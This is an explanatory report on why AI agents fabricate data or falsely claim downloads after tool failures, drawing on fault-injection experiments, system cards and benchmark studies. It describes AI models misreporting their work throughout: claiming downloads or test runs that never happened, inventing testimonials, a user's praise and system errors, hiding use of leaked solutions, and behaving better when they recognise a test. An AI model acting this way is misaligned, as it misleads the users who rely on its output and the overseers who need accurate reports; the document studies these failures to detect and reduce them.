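Some tests have accidentally rewarded agents for skipping tool calls. In an earlier version of Gurram's analysis, Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to resist 95% of the corrupted inputs, but it had hardly called any tools.

Training on people's preferences can also encourage an agent to report data it hasn't fetched. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during further training, and it can learn the same preference. A rater with this preference would probably choose a finished chart with a clean source line over a message saying that the office's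 website was hard to use.

Scoring cannot explain why models start inventing facts, because they do so before anyone trains them on graded answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that a model that predicts text well can be expected to produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. The later paper accepts this, attributing the first errors to statistical pressure in early training and using scoring to explain why they persist.

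A model also does not necessarily learn the strategy that the arithmetic shows is best for a test. All the major developers face similar public benchmarks, yet in Kotawala's test with non-existent financial series, the Claude models declined to answer while GPT-5.4 almost always gave a number. A developer's own training choices can evidently outweigh the pressure from public tests.

Penalizing wrong answers does not guarantee more caution either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same. Under this scoring, an answer that is 60% likely to be right still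 raises the expected score, so a dataset filled in to maximize that score could contain many wrong numbers.

Scoring that rewards guessing seems to push agents toward inventing data, but this explains a wrong number better than it explains a false claim to have downloaded it. Measuring how much scoring matters would require training the same model with and without that reward and comparing how often it invents data.

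### Whether the model knows it fetched nothing

An agent that claims a download it never made may simply be continuing a familiar pattern, in which data follows a request for data. It may have learned in training that a confident report is rewarded more than an admission of failure. Or it may have information that no download took place and report one anyway. These explanations can all apply to the same run, but they call for different kinds of prevention. The harness must supply information about what ran if the model has none it can use, but if the model already has that information, developers could train the model to disclose it.

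Most of Gurram's cases look like pattern continuation, because a model trying to avoid a tool would have little reason to write a request for it first. One of the incidents Anthropic found while monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1 is also hard to explain as a strategy. The model was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It made up a user's name, claimed that this user had written "well done Claude!", and reset the count to zero. Anthropic describes such erratic behaviour as very rare.

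Halstead and Westover looked for evidence in the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini writes before it answers. They asked the model for the output of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that its reasoning often shows intentional deception when requests like this are difficult, although they suggest other hypotheses to test. A harness that ended the run too soon could explain Gurram's runs, but it is unlikely to explain these cases.

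Often the reasoning is less revealing. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that sent emails to promote their projects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and engagement numbers, and in its reasoning described them only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This shows what the numbers were for, but not whether the model recognized that they were false.

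Reasoning text may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If Astra's reasoning does not mention that a download never happened, that is only weak evidence that the model did not know this.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from a tool that describes in writing a model's internal activity at a given word. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and proposed two strategies. It could not run code, but it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The tool's descriptions at those words indicated that no test had taken place and that the model was "inventing a narrative" of one.

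This is good evidence that the model had the relevant information when it made the false claim. But it is only one example, from an analysis of transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The descriptions are also machine-written and may overstate what the activity means. Even if they are accurate, they show that the model distinguished an invented result from a real one, but not that it aimed to deceive anyone.

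Models can also leave out where an answer came from when the evidence is in front of them. In another test, Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files. In a small sample, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. As with invented data, the user was misled about how the model got the answer, although using a file in the project is not the same as inventing data.

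Ignorance of where the data came from therefore cannot explain every case, at least for recent Claude models. The economist's agent had written in its working notes that it knew the figures, and that sentence was still in its context when it reported a download, so better access to the trace would not have helped. Training it to disclose in its final message that it had filled in figures from memory might have helped.

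### What developers report about 2026 models

Developers now test for behaviour close to this, and newer Claude models generally do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test designed to provoke the failure by withholding a tool the model needs. Earlier models often wrote out both a tool call and a made-up result. Mythos Preview avoided inventing things in 84.8% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

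The next generation improved on a different measure. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the June system card, 4.6% of the new model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarises the same card, describes recurring failures across 886 real sessions inside Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

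Anthropic used a classifier to search Mythos 5.1's training runs for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. The classifier flagged 0.18% of runs, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In a separate set of about 4,100 simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to misrepresent files and tool outputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

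These percentages measure different things under different conditions, so the difference between 4.6% and 0.18% does not show a trend. None of them measures how often an agent with web access fills a table from memory and reports the data as downloaded. The economist's request may be riskier than most of these tests, because the agent can produce plausible values from memory and the user is unlikely to notice.

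*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs in which a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, misreported its own work. The post appeared on 11 November 2026, two days after the model's release. The numbers the model reported for its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to change what the solutions did. The model's account was so convincing that peralice first took the automatic graders' warnings for false alarms. Peralice calls the findings very tentative.

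Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this changes the results. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. If fabrication responds in the same way, developers' tests will understate how often it happens in ordinary work.

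## What agents do when the source fails or returns only part of the data

An agent that tries to fetch the data can still report something else when a server times out, a file is locked, or a long reply is cut off. In an experiment published in November 2026, four agents usually gave no figure when a source refused them access, but they gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs when the source returned only part of the data without an error message.

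### Making tools fail on purpose

Kaynar and colleagues used *fault injection*, deliberately making a tool fail and recording what the agent did next. Each agent had eight tools for reading and writing files, querying a database, requesting data from a web server, running commands and doing arithmetic. The files, databases and server on the test machine were real, so an agent that tried to open a locked file got an error from the operating system itself.

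The minimum number of tool calls needed for each of the 30 tasks ranged from two to seven. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the obvious one failed. Kaynar and colleagues ran each task three times with every type of fault that could apply to it, for a total of 525 runs per agent and 2,100 overall. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a repeated call had a 50% chance of working. The other faults persisted, so the agent had to find another route or report that it had no answer.

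Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known one. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of runs.

| Fault | What the agent received | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Some of the rows, or web data with altered numbers | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
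| Timeout | No reply in time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | A message that the server was unavailable | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | A demand for credentials | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Command failed | An error code | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | A message that the item did not exist | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | A message that the database was locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
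| All faults | | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

Kaynar and colleagues call the wrong answers fabrications, so their headline figure is that agents fabricated in 17.3% of runs. Their use of the word is broader than recall from training memory and presumably covers even an ordinary slip in arithmetic. The agents could hardly have recalled the right figures, because the databases were made for the test. The economist's agent, by contrast, can fall back on remembered unemployment rates if the statistics office refuses its request, and this may make a made-up answer more likely.

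The success rate after a permission denial is low partly because the testbed stopped agents from unlocking the file themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of right answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The share for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

The next table shows how the agents also differed, again in percentages of runs. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the two Llama models date from 2024.

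| Agent | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only five points in accuracy. But when Haiku failed to find the right answer, it stated a wrong one about half the time, while DeepSeek did so about one time in six. For someone who relies on the output, this difference probably matters more than the difference in accuracy.

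Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. They calculate that the fault explains 6.1% of the variation in wrong answers and the model 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the ranking could change with a different choice of models. Better evidence for their conclusion is that every agent gave the most wrong answers when it received partial data. Even DeepSeek gave a wrong answer in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

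The 38.3% figure is uncertain in both directions. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the reply was a single row, so the rate among agents that received damaged data was probably higher. But weak models also make mistakes when every tool works. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults, but they don't report how often the agents were wrong in those runs.

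### A correct sum of half a table

One of these runs produced the revenue total described earlier, $32,000 instead of $48,750. The truncated read looked like any other successful one, and the agent presented the partial sum as the "total revenue across all rows".

The sum was correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. The false part was "across all rows", for which the agent had no evidence. It also could not have worked out the rest from the rows it had. The missing half held $16,750, and doubling the sum would have given $64,000, which is too high by almost as much as the reported sum was too low. The agent needed outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table, and it didn't look for any.

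### The evidence for silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues attribute wrong answers to silent ingestion, in which an agent uses a damaged reply without questioning it. They contrast this with another explanation, that an agent repeatedly retries a failing call, collects confusing output and eventually invents an answer because it is running out of steps. If that explanation were right, wrong answers should be most common after many retries.

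When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once gave a wrong answer in 20.7% of runs. Agents that retried it three or more times gave a wrong answer in 7.0% of runs and no answer in 82.2%.

The retry counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a truncated reply doesn't register as a failed call. Runs with truncated data therefore almost always count as having few retries, and they also had the most wrong answers. Where the source refused access, the share of wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The counts are evidence against the idea that agents invent answers because repeated attempts have failed, but they add little to the comparison between faults.

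Agents rarely questioned damaged data. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a wrong answer. In this testbed, a repeated call would have returned damaged data again, so the agent needed another tool or source to find the gap.

The best evidence comes from a test that changed only the reply, or payload. The agents did the same 27 tasks in each version, with the fault at the same point. One version returned misleading partial data, another a valid but empty reply, and another a notice that the data was unavailable.

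| Reply | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Valid but empty | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Data unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Since everything else stayed the same, the partial data must have caused most of the extra wrong answers. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek, whose rate of wrong answers fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so its wrong answers evidently had other causes too.

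The share of runs with no answer hardly changed between the three versions, so an explicit refusal did not make agents give up more often. It seems to have led them to try the second route, where many found the right answer. People who build data tools sometimes prefer to return whatever they have instead of an error, but that was the worse choice for these agents.

### Whether the agent could have noticed

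Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar gap with different tasks, including travel booking and stock trading. Six models each worked through 24 tasks in which a tool returned either an explicit error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list with one item missing. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error, but in only 58.8% after a wrong value. Even the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had not tampered with anything.

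An agent can notice a problem only if something it sees reveals the problem. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated shops and airlines. In one fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it has not, and the agent can find out only by reopening the booking. The agent sometimes reopened the booking after telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

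He and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs, and too late in the other 27. An error rate alone therefore can't show whether an agent ignored a warning or never saw one, and the two problems need different repairs. If a tool reports "500 of 1,000 rows" and the agent overlooks it, the agent needs better checking. If the tool returns 500 rows without a total, changing the tool is the more promising repair.

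### Removing the reasoning, or asking for honesty

Kaynar and colleagues also tried two changes to the agents themselves. The first removed step-by-step reasoning, so the agents went straight to the next action. Wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% of runs with partial data, while the share of right answers barely changed. Reasoning apparently helped the agents withhold answers they had no basis for, but did not help them solve more tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent that writes "this result looks incomplete" has a chance to stop before using the result.

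Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length noticed problems less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points. The reasoning models changed course more often after a fault, by 10.4 points, but recovered no more often.

The two experiments don't directly contradict each other. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan's ordinary models could still comment on a result before acting. Kraishan also judged whether an agent had noticed a problem by what it said next, so a suspicion that appeared only in its private reasoning may not have counted. Letting an agent write down its thoughts about a result seems sensible, but a reasoning model won't necessarily spot a gap.

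The other change was a short instruction to say when data was unavailable and never make up a value that no tool had returned. It lowered the rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no drop in correct ones. The rate of wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% after a permission denial and from 13% to 7% after a demand for a login.

With partial data, the instruction didn't help, and wrong answers went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats half a table as the whole table has no cue to apply the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second model that monitored the agent, and it too was least effective with partial data. Kraishan gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a more general instruction to check each tool result, but they detected no more faults than without it.

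The economist could reasonably add "do not make up data" to her request, since this is easy to do and may prevent some fabrication after a refusal. A more specific instruction, such as to count the years in each reply and compare them with the ten she asked for, might protect her against a truncated file, but neither experiment tested an instruction like this.

### What happened in working research systems

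Tests with staged faults show how often agents fail under chosen conditions, but not what happens with real archives. The incident catalogue by Kuznetsov and colleagues gives some idea, but it can't be used to estimate how often failures occur because it contains only incidents that someone noticed and could document. People discovered some of these only by reading the session logs.

Several incidents began with a failed retrieval. Two of the group's systems substituted random numbers for data they failed to download, and the group's code checker now blocks this pattern. In another system, the extraction of climate data failed and left an empty table. The system still wrote a fluent final answer without any climate model data and did not tell the user. The same system also reported the 392-kilometre distance to the coast, which the language model supplied from training memory.

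Agents also invented identifiers. Climate archives label each dataset with fixed names for the model and the version of the run, and searches work only with the exact names. When an agent didn't know a name, it often made up a plausible one, so the group's software now checks every proposed name against the archive's live list. In a literature review, an agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent codes that identify papers, and 7 of them had never appeared in its search results. Some contained formatting errors that Kuznetsov and colleagues recognised as typical of recall from training.

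An agent that loses access to a source can also substitute something similar. In one project, an agent had selected ten climate models, three of them because their high resolution captured the region's mountains. In a later session, the agent replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and presented the result as "the ten selected models". All the data was real, and a user would have had to compare the two sessions to find the change.

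Some of the misleading output came from the surrounding software. After an update broke a literature search, it returned "no relevant documents found" 28 times instead of an error, and the model answered without the literature. A hazard database with gaps in its coverage returned "no disasters recorded for this location" for a coastal city prone to storm surges, which a reader could easily mistake for good news. In both cases, an agent that accurately relayed its tools' output could still give a false impression. An agent's account of a failure is not always reliable either. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a GPT-4o banking agent that invented system errors.

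### Better tools for fetching virus sequences

If many wrong values start with a failed or partial retrieval, fetching the data more reliably should prevent some of them. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026, published on Anthropic's website) describes a test of this idea with NCBI Virus, a large US portal for viral genetic sequences. Researchers usually select sequences there by setting filters on a web page, and an agent cannot easily apply the same filters from a program.

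Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*. They wrote 120 requests, such as all Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025, and found the correct number of sequences for each by hand on the website. Each agent tried every request three times and had to return the exact number. The researchers then told the agents to use *gget virus*, a tool they had built that applies the filters, fetches large results in batches and retries failed requests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

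| Agent | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 92.8 |
| Biomni (using Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5 | 90.0 |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |

Without the tool, agents often returned too few sequences because they stopped partway through a long download. Some returned too many because they applied the filters wrongly. One request about Ebola should have produced 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts.

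Luebbert's team used those sequences to estimate when the 2014 outbreak began. The complete set gave January 2014. One of the incomplete sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 sequences came closest to the full dataset but was the most likely to mislead someone, because it gave a believable date, April 2014. That estimate was three months late because the agent had retrieved no sequences from Guinea.

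The test measures wrong retrieval, not recall or invention, and an agent can get the right count without finding the right sequences. The comparison also favours the tool somewhat, because Nasri and colleagues designed it to reproduce the filters of the website that supplied the right answers. But the weaker agents improved far too much for that to explain, since they had the same requests and target both times.

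Some errors remained because agents misused the output of *gget virus*, usually by filtering it again incorrectly. GPT-5.2-pro ignored the instruction to use the tool in 25 of its 360 runs. In the condition without the tool, GPT-5.5 once found it by itself, and that run gave its only right answer in three attempts at the question.

GPT-5.5 gained only about eight points from the tool, and newer models may need it even less. Luebbert accepts that agents could soon use such portals without help, but argues that a fixed tool would still be cheaper and easier to audit than a method the agent reinvents each time.

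### Hydrology, and scripts that stop crashing

Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, report an even larger improvement, from about 5% to 82%. They gave six models seven tasks on simulated and observed river flow, rainfall and evaporation. In one condition the model wrote its own Python script, and in the other it chose from 24 ready-made tools and listed the order in which to run them. Each model attempted each task four times per condition, for a total of 168 runs in each.

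| Outcome | Own script | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 137 |
| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 8 |
| Obviously wrong | 21 | 0 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 111 | 23 |

In one of the plausible but wrong results, GPT-5 drew a polished chart of the water balance in six river basins. Its values were within 1–2% of the correct ones, but it had failed to allow for grid cells that are partly sea. Different models often made the same mistake. On one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, so asking another model would probably not have exposed the error.

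The jump from 5% to 82% is weaker evidence about fetching data than the virus results are, because both conditions gave the model the location of the data and most of the tools analyse data instead of retrieving it. The models also had to write each script in one go, without first looking at the files, which is harder than the way most agents work.

In the journal's open review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, a referee asked whether some harmless rounding differences had counted as errors, since a result was marked correct only if its numbers matched the reference exactly. The referee also pointed out that if the reference results came from the same tools, a mistake in a tool would go unnoticed. These objections make the size of the gap uncertain, but they can't explain the 111 crashed or incomplete runs.

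Zhou and colleagues sent each of the 111 crashed scripts back to the model with its error message and allowed up to three repairs. After repair, 61 scripts ran to the end, but only 6 of them gave correct results. Another 16 gave obviously wrong results, and 39 gave plausible but wrong ones, raising the total number of plausible but wrong results from 27 to 66. The three strongest models produced two-thirds of that increase. With the ready-made tools, repairs added six correct results and no plausible but wrong ones.

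An agent can clear an error message without getting the right data. If the economist's download failed and she asked the agent to repair its script, a version with the fifty rates typed in would also run without an error, so she would need to check what the new script had fetched before treating the problem as solved.

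## Why fabricated data pass casual checking

The economist would probably look over her file before using it. She might check that all five countries and ten years are there, that the rates are percentages in a normal range, that the chart names the statistics office and that the script ran without an error. The fabricated file would pass all these checks, because they establish only that the file looks like unemployment data. A model trained on a lot of unemployment data can easily produce such a file.

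### What a quick look covers

The agent laid out the table itself, so the columns line up, the years run in order and no cell is empty. Real downloads are often messier, with footnote marks, missing years and notes about changes in the survey, so the fabricated file may look better than a genuine one.

Counting the rows doesn't help much either, because a row count can't detect a wrong value inside a row. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, a 2026 paper on an agent that lists flights, reports that in 25 of 943 answers containing results, the agent got an identifier wrong in an otherwise real set of rows.

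Unit and range checks usually catch mistakes typical of a person or a broken script, such as a misplaced decimal point or a column in thousands that should be in millions. A model that fills in a rate from memory has also learned the rate's unit and usual level, so most of its errors fall within the range a reader would accept.

Precise figures can make fabricated data more convincing. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a research agent that credited an investment fund with a return of exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such detailed figures are not public. In *AgentAM* (2026), an agent for metal 3D printing reported a "spatter index of 1.41" when it had no working tools. It also made up a 90% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.54 and an R² of 0.87 (a measure of how well a statistical model fits its data), details that readers usually take as a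 sign of careful work.

The source line under the economist's chart is also just text the agent typed. If she looked up the office, she would find that it publishes unemployment rates for these countries, which would reassure her without showing that the agent had downloaded them.

Finally, the script ran without an error, but a script with typed-in numbers has less that can go wrong than one that must reach a server and read its reply. Even a successful request is weak evidence that the answer is correct. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) tested models on 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned something unusable. It counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the tool output couldn't support or blamed an invented rule or limitation. No answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but the share reached 45.3% when the tool reported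 success and returned a blanked-out, outdated or truncated value. Kaynar and colleagues saw some wrong answers after explicit errors, so the zero rate may not hold elsewhere, but apparently successful calls were more dangerous in both experiments.

### How little a passed check proves

A check is informative only if fabricated files fail it more often than real ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are fabricated, and a quick look passes 98% of the real files and 95% of the fabricated ones. Then 882 real files and 95 fabricated files pass. The chance that a file is fabricated was 10% before the check, and it is still 9.7% for a file that passes.

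The same check would be useful against clumsier fabrications. If only 20% of the fabricated files passed, the chance would fall to about 2%. These percentages are made up for illustration, but plausibility does become a weaker test as models improve, because a better model writes tables that are harder to tell from real ones, even when it has not fetched anything.

### Errors too small to see

Some errors are too small to notice in the table but large enough to ruin a calculation based on it. Suppose a country's output was 100 in one year and 102 in the next, so it grew by 2%. An agent recalls both levels from memory, and each may be wrong by up to 0.5%. Calculated growth is lowest if the first level is too high and the second too low, and highest if the errors are the other way round:

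lowest: (102 × 0.995) / (100 × 1.005) − 1 = 101.49 / 100.50 − 1 ≈ 1.0%

highest: (102 × 1.005) / (100 × 0.995) − 1 = 102.51 / 99.50 − 1 ≈ 3.0%

On a chart 12 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 120, an error of 0.5 moves a point by half a millimetre. A reader wouldn't notice the shift, but the growth rate calculated from the data could be half or one and a half times the true rate.

Between those extremes, the typical error in the growth rate is about 0.4 percentage points if the two errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. If both levels are too high by the same percentage, the errors cancel and the growth rate is exactly right. Growth rates are therefore least reliable when the errors change from year to year, as they can when a model mixes data vintages.

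A single wrong year can also make steady growth look uneven. Suppose output grows by 2% twice, from 100 to 102 to 104.04. If only the middle level is 0.5% too high, growth appears to be 2.5% and then 1.5%, and an economist might well try to explain the false slowdown. The problem is worse when comparing two countries, because each growth rate can be off by about a point in opposite directions.

### Gurram's comparison of scoring methods

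Automatic scoring can be as superficial as a quick look. In the experiment with simulated tools, Gurram scored the same runs in three ways.

The benchmark's reference text for each task described the task but did not contain the answer. For a weather question, it might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The text-matching score accepted an answer if the start of the reference appeared near the start of the answer, or if the answer contained one of the reference's first three longer words. An answer giving any temperature for Mumbai would pass. Three language models also judged each answer against the same reference, and the majority decided.

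The third method was a validator, a program that compared the trace with what a correct run should contain. It checked that the agent had called the right tools with the right inputs, that any booking or order had gone through, and that the values in the answer matched the correct tool output. Gurram could recompute that output because most of the simulated tools always return the same values for the same inputs.

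The table shows the percentage of runs that each method counted as correct. It covers 306 runs per model, except o3-mini, which had 35.

| Model | Text matching | Three AI judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 48.6 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2 | 43.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8 | 20.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3 | 30.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6 | 28.1 | 32.7 |
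| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4 | 29.4 | 5.6 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash fell from 63.4% to 5.6% because it ran no tool in 94% of these runs. Its answers still named the right city or event, which was enough for text matching. It beat o3-mini on the text-matching score, although o3-mini had the highest validator score. The AI judges were stricter, but they accepted more of Gemini's answers than of GPT-4.1-nano's, although GPT-4.1-nano was right ten times as often. These are all older models in one harness, so the table is more useful for comparing scoring methods than for choosing a model.

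Human annotators also made mistakes. Three annotators marked 100 runs as correct or incorrect and agreed unanimously on 91. Their agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.877, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The validator could score 85 of these runs, and its result differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18. Gurram compared these 18 cases with the recomputed tool output. The output supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous, for example because an agent had named an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

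The annotators saw only the task descriptions, not the values that the tools should have returned. In eight of the disputed runs, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators accepted it because the reference text gave them no value to compare it with. In four others, the agent correctly refused to book a slot that was already taken or to cancel an event that didn't exist. The annotators marked these refusals wrong because the reference text was written as if the action had happened.

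Their close agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but not that the standard was good. If two colleagues also approved the economist's chart without opening the office's data, their approval would add very little evidence that the chart was accurate.

Some caution is warranted because only one person settled the disputes, and Gurram developed the validator while inspecting parts of the same data. Neither problem much affects the eight runs without a tool call, because the trace shows whether a tool ran.

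### Models that describe the chart they expect

A model can also look at a chart and report something that isn't there. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) introduces a test of this called *bluffbench*.

Researchers secretly altered 11 well-known datasets, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plot each one and describe the chart. Each model did this three times per dataset, giving 33 descriptions per model. In *mtcars*, a table of car models used in many programming tutorials, the researchers replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus its own, so more powerful cars now seemed to use less fuel. In the answers quoted for *mtcars*, all three models reported that fuel efficiency fell as horsepower rose, although the chart showed the opposite.

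The test also included 13 invented datasets whose names suggested a pattern that the data did not follow. In one, exam scores hardly depended on study time, except for a sudden jump among students who studied for 20 to 25 hours a week. The models could not have memorised these datasets, and they scored roughly 50–65% on them. On the altered familiar datasets, all three models scored below 10% in the first round.

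*LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports that when columns had neutral names such as "x" and "y", Gemini 2.5 Pro described 85% of the charts correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and GPT-5.2 100%, so an inability to read charts does not explain the gap. In another test, a separate copy of the model described each chart but was not told what the data were about. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually treated them as unreliable or ignored them. More thinking time didn't help with the altered familiar datasets either. In a talk for Posit, Couch described a model whose private notes said the relationship was positive, but whose answer to the user said it was negative.

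Newer models are much better at this. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) lists each model that set a new record on the altered familiar datasets.

| Model | Release | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
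| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Most of Fable 5's failures came from tasks that a safety filter had passed to an older model, so 73% probably understates its ability. But newer models may have seen the test in their training data. Couch and Altman expect that a human data scientist would score close to 100%, but they don't report testing any.

The harder *bluffbench2*, which Posit (2026) released in July, contains hidden faults of the kind found in real data, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns or mixed units. In one case close to fabrication, most of the cholesterol readings in a set of patient data are real, but those from one hospital site lie exactly on a fitted line because someone filled them in with a formula. The best models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit stresses that the faults are subtle and that models usually mention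 more obvious ones. These scores predate Fable 5.2.

### Asking a model to check its own table

If the economist asks her agent whether the table looks right, and the agent just rereads it, the agent can compare the numbers only with what it learned in training, which is also where the table came from. The table will probably look right to the agent whether or not the numbers match the office's.

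A high score on *bluffbench* would not remove this problem. The models in that test failed to notice that the data contradicted their expectations. A table filled from memory agrees with those expectations, so there is no contradiction to notice. Charting the data would not help either, because the chart would show the expected pattern and the agent could describe it accurately. This can happen in practice. Altman and Couch mention that Gemini 3 Pro often made up its own data to plot and ignored the dataset it had been given.

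Asking a second model is not much better if it sees only the answer and the record of the agent's run. Kaynar and colleagues tried this in an early version of their monitor, which asked a language model whether an agent's final answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers the model rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were right. They conclude that the model was judging something it could not verify. A model trained on similar text may also remember the same wrong figure, and its agreement would then be misleading.

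Asking the agent to download the rates and list every difference is more useful, because it calls for a comparison with the source. The economist would still have to confirm that the agent downloaded the rates.

### Whether an expert would notice

The economist's expertise helps when a fabricated value conflicts with something the economist knows more precisely than the model does. For example, someone who has studied one district for years may remember that a factory closed in 2016 and expect unemployment to jump. A model that fills the table with typical values would probably leave out the jump, and the expert would notice.

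An expert has less of an advantage with famous national series, because few economists can recall ten years of unemployment rates for five countries to the decimal, and a strong model may reproduce them more accurately. Expertise also helps little when the error is small. In the virus example, the outbreak date of April 2014 was wrong but believable.

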